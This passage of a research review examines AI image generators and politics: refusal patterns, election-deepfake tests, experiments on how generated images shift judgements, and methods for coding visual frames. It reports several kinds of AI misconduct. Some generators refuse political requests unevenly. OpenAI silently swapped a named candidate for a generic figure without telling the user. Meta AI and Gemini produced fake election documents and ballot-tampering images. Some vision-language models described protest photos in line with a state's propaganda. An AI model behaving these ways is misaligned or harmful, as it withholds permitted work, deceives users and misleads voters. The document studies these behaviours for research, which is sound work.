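Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 refused requests unevenly across contexts, and that almost all the refusals involved politics. It refused 72 percent of political requests about mainland China, 66 percent about Taiwan, 52 percent about Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50 percent about Russia, compared with under 17 percent for the English-speaking contexts. Taiwan is a democracy, so a reluctance to depict authoritarian governments cannot fully explain the pattern. The study used only 20 political requests per place, and language varied along with place. GPT-Image-1.5 showed no major skew, and Imagen 4 refused nothing.

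Refusal rates can also change suddenly, so a test's result can depend on the week it was run. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned 200 news headlines about eight US politicians into 400 requests for photographs. They sent these to three companies every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI refused 17 percent overall, Stability AI 15 percent and StarryAI none. But Stability AI refused almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64 percent and stayed high until two weeks after the election. During that period it refused 96 percent of requests for photographs of people on the presidential tickets.

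OpenAI also rewrote the requests it accepted. Every original request named a politician, but only 1 percent of the rewritten versions did. Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, became "a Caucasian male politician". A user who asked for Walz got a picture of someone else, with no notice that the system had declined to draw him. OpenAI's open refusals were inconsistent. When it blocked one wording of a request, it blocked a reworded version only 25 percent of the time.

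### Candidates and election scenes since 2025

Companies have loosened some of these limits. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Grok depicted all of them and Meta AI refused only the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT depicted about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Gemini had been among the strictest, but after an update that October it made realistic images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

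Public figures can fill in a form to opt out of OpenAI's image generator, so which of them it will depict depends partly on who has done so. A generator can also leave people out by failing to produce a likeness. Grok's and Meta AI's pictures of Zohran Mamdani, one of the New York candidates, did not look like him.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested whether AI image generators would make fake election scenes and documents. All six generators had produced convincing fakes in the spring. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements by October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how ChatGPT had begun answering requests for pictures of election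 fraud with cartoons, which people are unlikely to mistake for photographs. Meta AI, however, drew a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

When asked for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, another generator, drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. Ahmed's team gave the picture to Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots.

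*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), by the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures relaying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. In an earlier NewsGuard test, DALL-E made pictures relaying only 2 of 20 false news claims. The two tests used different claims, so the rise from 10 to 80 percent is a rough comparison. It is unclear how the newer result fits with the Brennan Center's praise for OpenAI. The company may guard against pictures of election fraud more closely than against false pictures of candidates, or the new generator may behave differently from the version Ahmed's team tested.

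#### Do refusals favour one party?

The evidence does not show whether generators refuse requests about one party more often than requests about the other. The Brennan Center tested scenes and documents, not candidates, and NewsGuard's 80 percent is a single rate for all candidates. The Tow Center found that ChatGPT would depict both Vance and Harris, but its test, one scene with 15 people, is too small to compare parties.

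Greene and colleagues plot refusals for each politician but do not test for a party difference. Their data would not suit such a test, because six of the eight politicians were Democrats and each politician's requests came largely from different headlines, so a higher refusal rate for one politician could reflect what the headlines described. Only three requests were refused in every week of the study, one by OpenAI and two by Stability AI, and all three showed Democrats in a bad light. But three requests chosen at random would all have been about Democrats roughly 42 percent of the time, and two of the refused requests mentioned sex or sexual harassment, which a filter might block whoever the subject was.

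## What generated images do to the people who see them

Defaults, hidden prompt rewriting and refusals shape which generated pictures people see, but only a few experiments have tested how those pictures affect people's judgements. Most measure ratings of job candidates or beliefs about social groups, such as how many accountants are men. Much less evidence exists on political opinions.

### Guessing who does a job

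AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered studies, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. They showed US residents, recruited online, six generated faces each. Participants answered questions about every face and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a skewed set, in which all six people had the trait in question, and others saw an inclusive set. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. The last two columns of the table show how the estimates of people who saw faces differed from the estimates of those who didn't.

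| Question | Skewed set | Inclusive set | Estimates after skewed set | Estimates after inclusive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are white? | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant difference | Lower |
| What share of US accountants, maths scientists or tailors are men? | Six men | Three men and three women | Higher | Lower |
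| What share of Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six bearded men | Men with varying amounts of facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| What share of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | Six women with head coverings | Three women with and three without | Higher | Lower |

The all-white set may have had no significant effect because people already assumed that most chefs, dietitians and journalists were white. The study did not test this explanation.

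The lower estimates that AlDahoul and colleagues describe as a reduction in bias are not necessarily more accurate. The inclusive set for the first question showed one white person among six, or about 17 percent, in a country where most people are white. Anyone who took those six faces as a fair sample would have guessed far too low.

The studies also drew attention to the trait being estimated. Participants had to describe the facial hair of six Middle Eastern men before estimating how many Middle Eastern men have beards. People rarely do this with a picture beside a chatbot's answer, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use.

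The skewed pictures came from the 2023 model SDXL, and the inclusive ones came from versions that the researchers had retrained. SDXL would produce some of the skewed sets much more often than others. In the researchers' larger test of SDXL, about 91 percent of the accountants looked like men, so a user who asked for six accountants would have got six men about 56 percent of the time. Only 61 percent of the chefs looked white, so a user who asked for six chefs would have got six white-looking chefs about 5 percent of the time. A newer generator would have different odds. The studies are better evidence of how people respond to a lopsided set than of how often they see one.

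Images can influence people who see them only briefly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers. White men made up 85 percent of the results, although only 44.3 percent of US financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. They did this 100 times with different photographs, viewed the generated headshots in groups of three for 1.5 seconds each, and then repeated the task.

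Among people who saw the headshots, the white man's share of the choices rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. Among those who saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The headshots therefore added about 7 percentage points, but with only 100 participants in total, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

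In the study of generated headshots, the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations. A single photograph beside text moved political opinions by at most 0.1 standard deviations, while a male-dominated page of search results lowered estimates of women's share of parliament by 0.93 standard deviations. The effect of the headshots falls between these two, which is plausible because people probably have firmer views on police budgets than on what financial managers look like.

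Users often choose among several generated pictures, which gives them a chance to avoid a stereotype. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. People made fewer biased choices when the options included fewer stereotyped pictures. Making them aware of stereotypes was not enough to stop them from choosing stereotyped pictures that seemed harmless. Offering several variations therefore helps only if some of them avoid the stereotype.

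### Whether a label helps

AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had made them, but what participants were told made no significant difference to their estimates. The researchers designed the studies to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

Unsurprisingly, a label has little effect on this kind of error. People can know that software drew six male accountants without knowing how many accountants are men, so they may still treat the pictures as a rough sample.

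In other settings, believing that a source is AI can increase its influence. Glickman and Sharot also had people judge whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, with an AI giving its answer each time. The AI called too many sets sad, and people gradually began to do the same. By the last round, they called 61 percent of the sets sad in their own first answers, although only half were. The figure was 55 percent when the researchers presented the same AI's answers as another person's. This experiment tested an AI's judgements, though, and people may treat an illustration differently.

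Labels can also affect how people see unlabelled pictures. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews an experiment by Höltervennhoff and others in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images but made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with images made by people. If the same thing happens with framing, labelling generated pictures could make people trust a genuine photograph more, even when a search system has picked one of the most lopsided in its collection.

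### Attractive faces and real job candidates

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. They had 550 US adults rate a sample of the faces, along with photographs of real people, for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from each of the 23 generators with enough ratings to compare scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

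To find out whether such faces affect how people judge others, Alvero and colleagues ran a hiring experiment in which 570 US adults rated applicants for a customer success job. Eight of the profiles had the same written qualifications in all three groups but different pictures. One group saw photographs of real people, another saw retouched versions of those photographs, and the third saw AI-generated faces. Another twelve profiles, with photographs of real people, were identical for everyone.

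The AI faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 in the earlier ratings, and the real faces averaged 2.99. This gap is larger than the average for any single generator because the researchers picked eight generated faces with high ratings. The experiment therefore tests the effect of very attractive AI faces, and ordinary generated faces might have a smaller effect.

Participants advanced 84.8 percent of the candidates with AI-generated faces to an interview and 82.5 percent of those with real faces, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.265). They rated the candidates with AI-generated faces slightly higher on hireability and trustworthiness, by 0.16 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

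The AI faces had a clearer effect on how participants judged the twelve real candidates. Participants who had seen AI faces advanced 72.5 percent of the candidates to interview, compared with 77.4 percent in the group that saw only unretouched photographs. The AI-face group also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. The retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin.

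This looks like a contrast effect, in which people judge something against what they have recently seen. Psychologists showed in the 1980s that people rate others as less attractive after seeing highly attractive people. In the hiring experiment, participants also gave lower ratings for trustworthiness and suitability for a job.

The experiment does not establish that attractiveness was the cause, because the AI faces also looked more polished and regular, and the racial mix differed between the two sets. A simple contrast effect might be strongest for a candidate shown straight after an AI face, or grow as participants saw more AI faces, but Alvero and colleagues found no sign of either. The results for hireability and interviews need replicating, since their p-values were 0.042 and 0.037. The result for trustworthiness was stronger (p = 0.007).

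If the result holds up, a generated picture can change how people judge someone who isn't in it. Generated pictures might similarly change how people judge events. LeeYouk warns that spectacular synthetic pictures of wars and disasters may lead people to expect destruction to look more dramatic, so that they underestimate real events whose photographs are less striking. This is a hypothesis, and the hiring experiment supports it only indirectly.

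### Political opinions

No published experiment appears to have shown people ordinary AI-generated pictures of a protest, a candidate or a refugee family and then measured their political views. Research on deepfakes mostly tests whether people believe a fabrication instead.

*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,526 images from Instagram posts made between April and August 2024 about the US presidential race. AI-generated images did not get more likes and comments in general, but AI-generated memes did. Democrat-leaning accounts tended to use AI to support their own side, while Republican-leaning accounts more often used it to attack the other. The study measured engagement, which doesn't show that the images changed anyone's views, because people can like a meme they already agree with. Chang and colleagues note that earlier experiments with political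 memes found minimal effects, even over longer periods.

Research on photographs is therefore the best available guide to how generated political pictures affect viewers. If people respond mainly to what a picture shows, as the null result for labels suggests, a generated picture of burning cars beside a news summary should move opinions about as much as a photograph would. The effect could be smaller if people discount scenes they know never happened, or larger because a generator can produce a more stereotyped riot than any that photographers have captured.

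### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Effects measured in a survey may shrink in everyday use. The best test of this with an AI system used text. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and after eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

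Eight weeks of covert slant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimated that the covert slant moved 1 percent of voters toward the chatbot's position, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and that the open conversation moved 21 percent.

In the covert group, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The passages that mentioned it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many slanted conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest,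 but were no more persuaded.

An assistant that showed slanted pictures would have the same difficulty reaching people, because few conversations are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. When a user does ask about a protest, though, this difficulty disappears, because any picture the assistant adds will frame the protest in some way.

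Slant may also be harder to notice in pictures than in text. Participants with the covertly slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. They could recognise an argument for or against basic income, but an accurate photograph of a real event would give them little to object to. The experiment tested only text, so it can't show whether slanted pictures would go unnoticed or how much they would sway people.

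The study also has some evidence on how long effects last, which the photograph experiments did not measure. In a side test, the chatbot gave some participants a rosy view of social media during a conversation that the researchers had asked them to have. This moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. A photograph's effect may fade faster than that of a paragraph of argument.

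### When small effects add up

Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. The same argument applies to pictures when one system serves very many people.

Take the imaginary generator from earlier, which shows disorder in 80 percent of its pictures of protests. Suppose that seeing disorder instead of a peaceful march moves opinion by d standard deviations, and that a share s of users see disorder. Compared with a generator that shows each half the time, the average shift is

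average shift = d × (s − 0.5)

In Caprini's experiment, swapping one picture for another moved opinions on police budgets by 0.09 standard deviations. With that value for d and 0.8 for s, the average shift is 0.027 standard deviations. If every voter had just seen one such picture, an evenly split vote would become roughly 51 to 49. If only one voter in 20 had seen one, about 5,000 people out of 10 million would change sides, enough to decide only an extremely close contest. Both estimates hold only if the effect lasts until people vote.

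The formula also shows that the skew must point the same way across users to move the total vote. If s is 0.5, the average shift is zero however large d is. If half of the users had a generator that favours disorder and the other half had one that favours peaceful marches to the same degree, both groups would see slanted pictures, but the total vote would not change.

The 1-point result for the covert chatbot has the same limitation. The chatbot argued against each participant's view, so it pushed supporters away from basic income and opponents towards it. The figure includes movement in either direction, so it is not a gain for one side. A company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way and would gain few votes from people who already agreed.

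Personalised pictures would also weaken the argument from scale. If an assistant showed Democrats and Republicans their own side's pictures, the two groups' shifts in opinion would largely cancel out overall, but the parties would move further apart.

A skew can also work against a common stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants started with a bias towards gender-stereotyped traits, then made the same kind of choice with a simulated AI. How their choices changed depended on the pattern of the AI's bias.

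Image generators share some skews in how they depict people. In Balestri's test, nearly all the people Gemini and GPT drew looked white, but the two generators' skews in sex ran in opposite directions and would partly cancel out across their users. A similar comparison of pictures of protests or migrants would show whether the argument from scale applies to political pictures.

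## Measuring which frame an image carries

To find out whether a system's protest pictures lean towards disorder, someone has to decide which frame each picture carries. This is harder than counting women or smiles, because a frame is an interpretation of the whole picture, and two careful people can interpret the same photograph differently.

### Four levels of meaning

Researchers often divide the task into the four levels that Lulu Rodriguez and Daniela Dimitrova set out in 2011. *Visual framing at scale* (Kim and Chen, 2026) attaches a question to each level. The last column applies these questions to the imaginary side-street photograph of the march.

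| Level | Question | The side-street photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Denotative | Who or what does the picture show? | A masked man, broken glass, riot shields |
| Stylistic or semiotic | How does it show them? | From close by, at street level, with the avenue out of view |
| Connotative | What does it suggest or make people feel? | Danger, a city out of control |
| Ideological | What values does it serve? | Keeping order matters more than the marchers' grievance |

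The first two levels are fairly easy to code. Most people can agree on whether a picture includes a riot shield, and software can measure contrast and colour from the pixels.

The other two are much harder, partly because the same object can support opposite readings. Kim and Chen point out that finding a police officer in a picture does not reveal whether the picture presents the officer as a protector or a threat. A still picture also has no explicit way to mark cause and effect. An article can report that the crowd threw bottles after the police charged, but a photograph of bottles in the air leaves viewers to infer the order of events.

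The ideological level is also hard to code because coders need a view of the politics to say whose values a picture serves, and their own sympathies can influence the answer. Readings also depend on what viewers already know. A coder who has never heard of a movement may see a raised fist as anger, while the movement's members see it as a greeting.

The levels build on one another, since a picture suggests danger through what it shows and how it shows it. Researchers can therefore judge the frame directly, or they can record the simpler elements and work out which combinations go with which frame.

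### What human coders agree on

The traditional method starts with a codebook, a written set of definitions and examples. Two or more coders independently apply it to the same pictures, and the researchers measure how often the coders agree.

Raw agreement can mislead. If two coders each label 10 percent of pictures "disorder" at random, they will agree on 82 percent of them, mostly because both say "no" so often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

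κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If these two coders agreed on 91 percent of the pictures, their kappa would be only 0.5.

Kim and Chen collected 245 news pictures of Black Lives Matter protests from 16 US outlets. Two coders decided whether each picture fitted the "protest paradigm", a pattern of coverage that dwells on conflict and makes protesters look deviant, or a solidarity frame, which emphasises unity and shared goals. They agreed on 95.5 percent of the pictures for the protest paradigm (kappa 0.87) and 91.8 percent for solidarity (kappa 0.81). The protest paradigm figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 65 percent of the pictures by chance.

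Several choices helped the coders agree. They did not know which outlet had published a picture. They could put unclear pictures, such as one that showed only the back of a single protester's head, into a third category. When a picture contained conflicting elements, they labeled it by the dominant one. This last rule loses information, because a picture of a line of police in front of a huge peaceful crowd gets only one label.

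Arora and colleagues set their coders a broader task and got much lower agreement. Two of the researchers labelled 600 news pictures with any number of 15 general frames, such as "economic" or "public opinion". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.393, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. On average, 61 percent of the labels a picture received came from both coders. Arora and colleagues consider this in line with earlier work on framing, which is a subjective task, but that doesn't make the labels more dependable. Coders seem to agree more easily on two well-defined frames for one kind of event than on 15 frames for all news.

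Practice and discussion can raise agreement between coders a lot. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) had two coders label seven frames in news articles about the 2022 US mpox epidemic. Their kappa averaged 0.57 across the frames in the first round, with a low of 0.39 for one frame, and rose to an average of 0.84 in the second. The definitions may have become clearer, or the rise may be partly due to the coders learning each other's habits.

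High agreement between coders does not prove that ordinary viewers see the same frame. Kim and Chen's coders came from outside the racial and national groups at the centre of the protests, which the researchers think made them less likely to rely on assumptions tied to American identities. It could also have made them miss meanings that an American viewer would notice immediately.

### Turning pictures into a vocabulary

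Two people can code a few hundred pictures, but large news sites publish hundreds of thousands a year. In Caprini's solution, software lists the elements in each picture, and the researcher counts them like words in a sentence.

Caprini started with 22 US news outlets that two media-rating organisations both placed on the same side of politics. From their Twitter accounts, she collected 246,663 articles published between December 2019 and December 2020, each with the lead image that appears in its preview. Microsoft's image analysis software then processed every picture. Caprini sorted what it found into three classes, modelled on grammar:

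| Class | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Who is in the picture | Name, sex, party, how prominent the person is |
| Adjectives | How the picture shows them | Close-up, position, smile, anger, direction of gaze |
| Context | What surrounds them | Fire, vehicles, written signs, indoor setting |

To recognise politicians, Caprini trained the software on at least nine portraits of every member of four recent Congresses. A person's prominence depends 70 percent on how much of the picture the face fills and 30 percent on how close it is to the lines that divide the picture into thirds, where photographers often place their subject. Caprini counted an emotion only if the software was at least 80 percent confident. The vocabulary includes a "triggered emotion", the average expression of the people looking at someone. This measure would distinguish a senator surrounded by smiling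 faces from one surrounded by angry ones.

Single elements miss a lot, so Caprini also recorded combinations. Neighbouring words in a text usually belong together, as in "boy smiles". Pictures have no word order, so she combined elements that share a location, such as a face and the smile on it, or that appear in the same picture. About 4,900 of the vocabulary's roughly 11,000 entries are combinations.

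Every entry has a plain description, so a reader can check what the software counted. This is an advantage over image search vectors, whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

### The leave-out estimator

Once pictures are reduced to lists of elements, researchers can measure how differently two groups of outlets illustrate the news. Caprini did this with the leave-out estimator, which the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy developed for political speech.

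The estimator is based on an observer who guesses whether a picture comes from a Democrat-leaning or a Republican-leaning outlet. The observer starts at even odds and updates them after learning about one element drawn at random from the picture. The estimator is the average probability that the observer then gives to the correct side. A value of 0.5 means that the elements carry no information about the outlet's leaning, and a value of 1 means that any single element identifies it.

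A simple calculation would find partisanship even where none exists. The vocabulary has thousands of entries and a picture contains few of them, so many entries will appear mostly on one side by chance. An element that occurs in only one picture would seem to identify that picture's side with certainty. The leave-out estimator avoids this by removing each picture from the data before guessing its source, and it ignores elements that appear in only one picture.

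For an element e and a picture i, the probability that the source leans Democratic is

ρ₋ᵢ(e) = D₋ᵢ(e) / [D₋ᵢ(e) + R₋ᵢ(e)]

where D₋ᵢ(e) and R₋ᵢ(e) are the shares that e makes up of all the elements in Democrat-leaning and Republican-leaning pictures, leaving out picture i. The estimate is then

π = ½ × [average over D pictures of Σ qᵢ(e) ρ₋ᵢ(e) + average over R pictures of Σ qᵢ(e) (1 − ρ₋ᵢ(e))]

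where qᵢ(e) is the share of picture i's own elements that are e, and the sums run over all elements.

Take two outlets, one on each side, that publish three protest pictures each. Only three elements occur:

| Outlet | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat-leaning | Armed police, sign | Armed police, sign | Armed police, fire |
| Republican-leaning | Fire, sign | Fire, sign | Fire, armed police |

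The Democrat-leaning outlet's first picture is left out of the element counts used to score it. The outlet's other two pictures contain four elements, two of them armed police, one a sign and one fire. Armed police make up half of these elements and one sixth of the Republican-leaning outlet's, so seeing them gives the correct side a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75. Signs make up a quarter of the Democrat-leaning outlet's elements and a third of the Republican-leaning outlet's, which gives 0.43. The picture's score is the average of these two probabilities, 0.59.

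The second picture is identical and also scores 0.59. In the third, armed police again give 0.75, but none of the outlet's other pictures shows fire, so fire gives 0 and the score is 0.375. The three scores average 0.518. The Republican-leaning outlet's pictures are the same with fire and armed police swapped, so its average is also 0.518, as is the estimate for both outlets.

If each picture had stayed in the data used to guess its own source, the result would have been 0.583, and more than three quarters of the apparent difference would have come from this overlap. Six pictures are far too few for a reliable estimate either way, but the overlap also causes this problem in large collections with large vocabularies.

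#### Pictures compared with text

Caprini calculated the estimate separately for 26 two-week periods. It ranged from 0.516 to 0.534 and averaged about 0.525. When she assigned the pictures to the two sides at random, it stayed close to 0.5, so chance does not explain the result. The same method gave about 0.52 for the speech of members of Congress around 2000.

The estimate averaged 0.516 for the full text of about three quarters of the same articles. Caprini concludes that the outlets' pictures are as partisan as their words, and on average more so.

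The estimator compares only a single visual element with a single word or phrase. A picture in the data has about 13 elements, while an article has hundreds of words, so a whole article could well reveal more about its outlet than its picture does, even though each word reveals less than each element. A different list of visual elements would also have produced a different estimate.

The estimator has another limit when applied to AI systems, because it only measures how easily two sets of pictures can be told apart. An image generator has no party label, so researchers would have to compare its pictures with another system's or with a collection of news photographs. A result of 0.5 would mean that the two sets look alike, but both could still show nearly every protest as a riot.

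### Fire and armed police

Caprini looked at one subject at a time to see which elements separate the two sides. In coverage of the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, the strongest markers of Republican-leaning outlets were fire, vehicles and darkness, with explosions ranked slightly lower. The strongest markers of Democrat-leaning outlets were people with written text, such as protest signs, followed by weapons and armed soldiers or police.

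Caprini reads the first group as emphasising disorder and the second as emphasising protest and tension with militarised police. The software supplied only the elements, so it is her interpretation that showing armed police frames the police critically. This is plausible, and her experiment on police budgets supports it, since people who saw officers in riot gear wanted deeper cuts than people who saw burning cars.

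The individual markers are weaker evidence than the overall pattern. Caprini scored each marker by how much its use differed between the two sides, relative to the variation expected by chance. Fire scored 1.69, and the strongest Democrat-side marker scored 2.27. Researchers would usually want a score of about 2 for an element chosen in advance, and only the top three Democrat-side markers reach that. These 30 markers are also the highest scorers from a long list, in which some high scores will occur by chance. Several of them probably also come from the same photographs, because a photograph of a car burning at night adds to the counts for fire, vehicles and darkness.

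One marker of Democrat-leaning outlets was showing Republican members of Congress with no Democrats. An outlet may show a politician to criticise them, so counting how often each party's politicians appear is a poor test of which side a system favours.

The meaning of a marker can also change quickly. Caprini tracked images of fire month by month across all news and found that they became a sign of Republican-leaning outlets only after May 2020. Before then, the two sides had shown fire about equally, presumably because most pictures of flames had little to do with protests. An auditor using a 2019 list of markers would have missed the most distinctive element of coverage in summer 2020, and one applying the 2020 list to pictures of wildfires would find a partisan slant that wasn't there.

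### What the vocabulary misses

A vocabulary can't capture differences in elements it doesn't contain, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. For news about the environment, Caprini's estimates were so noisy that even random assignment often gave values far from 0.5. She suggests that the vocabulary lacks the elements that matter for that subject and warns that outlets' pictures could be highly partisan in ways it doesn't capture.

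The categories can also be too broad. One of the Republican-side markers is "explosion/fireworks", which covers both a bomb and a holiday display. Another covers a man who is a police officer, a soldier or a firefighter, so it can't distinguish a protest photograph with firefighters from one with riot police, even though the two carry very different frames.

Another gap is that the software locates faces but not most background items, so the data can show that a picture includes a man and a car, but not whether he is driving the car, hiding behind it or setting it on fire.

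Caprini argues that errors in the software should not affect the comparison, because the same software processed every picture. That works if the errors are equally common on both sides. If the software often misses fire in daylight, for example, and one side uses more daytime pictures, the error will look like a difference between the outlets.

### Asking a model to name the frame

Vision-language models let researchers measure frames more quickly, by describing a frame in words and asking the model whether an image carries it. *Leveraging VLLMs for Visual Clustering* notes that the older image classifiers common in social research cannot fully capture what images connote, and tests newer models' descriptions, which include these connotations.

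Arora and colleagues gave Pixtral-12B, an open model, news pictures and descriptions of the 15 frames they were studying. With an early prompt, the model labelled a picture "economic" whenever someone in it wore professional clothes, so they added an instruction not to do that. The model had jumped from the denotative level (a person in a suit) to the connotative one (money).

Pixtral shared at least one label with at least one of the two human coders on 84.2 percent of the 600 human-coded pictures. This is a lenient test. If a picture had two human labels, a model choosing two of the 15 labels at random would match at least one of them about a quarter of the time, and a model that favoured the most common frames would do better. Pixtral did much better than random choice, but the figure does not show how many of its labels were wrong.

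In the equivalent test on text, Mistral-7B shared at least one label with people on 95.7 percent of articles, but this measure hides many mismatches. Only 42 percent of the model's labels were ones that people had given, and it found 62 percent of the human labels. That is about one and a half model labels for every human one, although the researchers kept no more than three human labels per article. The wide gap they found between the number of frames in texts and in pictures may therefore be partly due to the text model giving too many labels.

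The model's most common mistake with pictures was to find no frame. The researchers excluded articles with no predicted frame, very short articles, and articles on sport and the media, which left about 154,000 of the 500,000. If the model misses frames more often in some kinds of picture, the remaining articles are not a representative sample of the news.

A 2026 benchmark by Lu and others also treats the frame as a label to predict. It tests whether models can sort news pictures into predefined frames, according to *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026).

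#### Labelling elements first

Kim and Chen object to asking a model directly which frame an image carries, because it is unclear what the answer is based on. The model might label a picture "protest paradigm" merely because it contains police, whether they are hitting someone or kneeling with the crowd. Researchers can ask for its reasons, but those may be made up afterwards.

The researchers instead split the work into steps. GPT-4o recorded six simple elements in each picture, including police, weapons, masked officials, and conflict between police and protesters. Ordinary image software measured colour contrast and saturation. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then estimated how strongly each element predicted the frame the human coders had chosen. The researchers applied the regression to 1,536 pictures from Google Images. They report high accuracy.

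The advantage is that anyone can see how much each element counts. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, though, because one of the predictors, conflict between police and protesters, is close to part of the label's definition. The codebook defines the protest paradigm partly as an emphasis on confrontation.

GPT-4o's element labels matched the human labels well, with kappas from 0.75 to 1. The lowest kappa was for conflict, the element closest to the frame itself. The test used only 40 pictures, so one picture could change a kappa a lot. For example, if people found masked officials in three pictures and the model found them in the same three plus one more, kappa would be 0.84. Even where the model made no mistakes in 40 pictures, its true error rate could be as high as 7 percent.

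In a more demanding comparison using text, *Computational frame analysis revisited* reports that GPT's kappa against the final human labels averaged 0.52 across seven frames, below the 0.57 the two coders reached with each other in their first round. GPT's kappa was 0.85 for one frame and 0.25 for another. Two frames that appeared in 9 and 10 percent of articles had kappas of 0.75 and 0.25, so rarity does not explain the gap. A good average can therefore hide a frame that the model barely recognises, and researchers need human labels to find it.

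### When the model's reading shifts

Vision-language models are imperfect measuring instruments because they can give different results for the same thing, depending on how the photographer took the picture, how the researcher asks the question and which language the researcher uses.

Wang and colleagues asked seven models to describe breeds of cat and dog and types of food. Some requests included a photograph of the animal or dish, either close up or in a wider scene, such as a dog playing with someone, but the question was always about the breed or food in general. The models had correctly recognised the subject in every picture, so their descriptions should have been the same. They differed significantly in 41.4 percent of the comparisons for animals and 71.4 percent for food, where chance would produce about 5 percent. The figure for food may be higher because there were more pictures,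 30 of each kind against eight for animals, which makes differences easier to detect.

The study did not test people or politics. A model that assesses a frame should notice how a picture presents its subject, but the presentation becomes a problem when it affects an answer that should not depend on it. For example, a model asked whether the people in a picture belong to a particular movement should not answer differently for a tight shot of one angry face than for a wide shot of the same group. *Bias in the Picture*, a benchmark of 1,343 pairs of news images and questions, also finds that visual context systematically shifts models' answers.

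The form of the question also matters. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took open-ended questions that models had answered correctly and asked them again as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Three of the models got at least one of the new versions wrong for more than 15 percent of the questions. The change affected questions about counting and spatial relations most. When responding to the new versions, the models also paid less attention to the relevant part of the image. In one model, that part received about 19 percent of the attention with open-ended questions and 12 or 13 percent with the other two kinds.

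Some of these errors would occur anyway, since a model that guesses right once will sometimes guess wrong the next time. Still, nearly all frame labelling uses yes-or-no questions or a fixed list, and frames often depend on the kinds of details the models got wrong, such as how many people are in the crowd and whether the police are facing it.

#### Sensitive pictures and the language of the question

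Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of political pictures in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They gathered 200 images on subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked nine open models, seven of them from China, to describe each image in neutral terms. They then checked whether each description advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by calling the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks a picture of a military parade.

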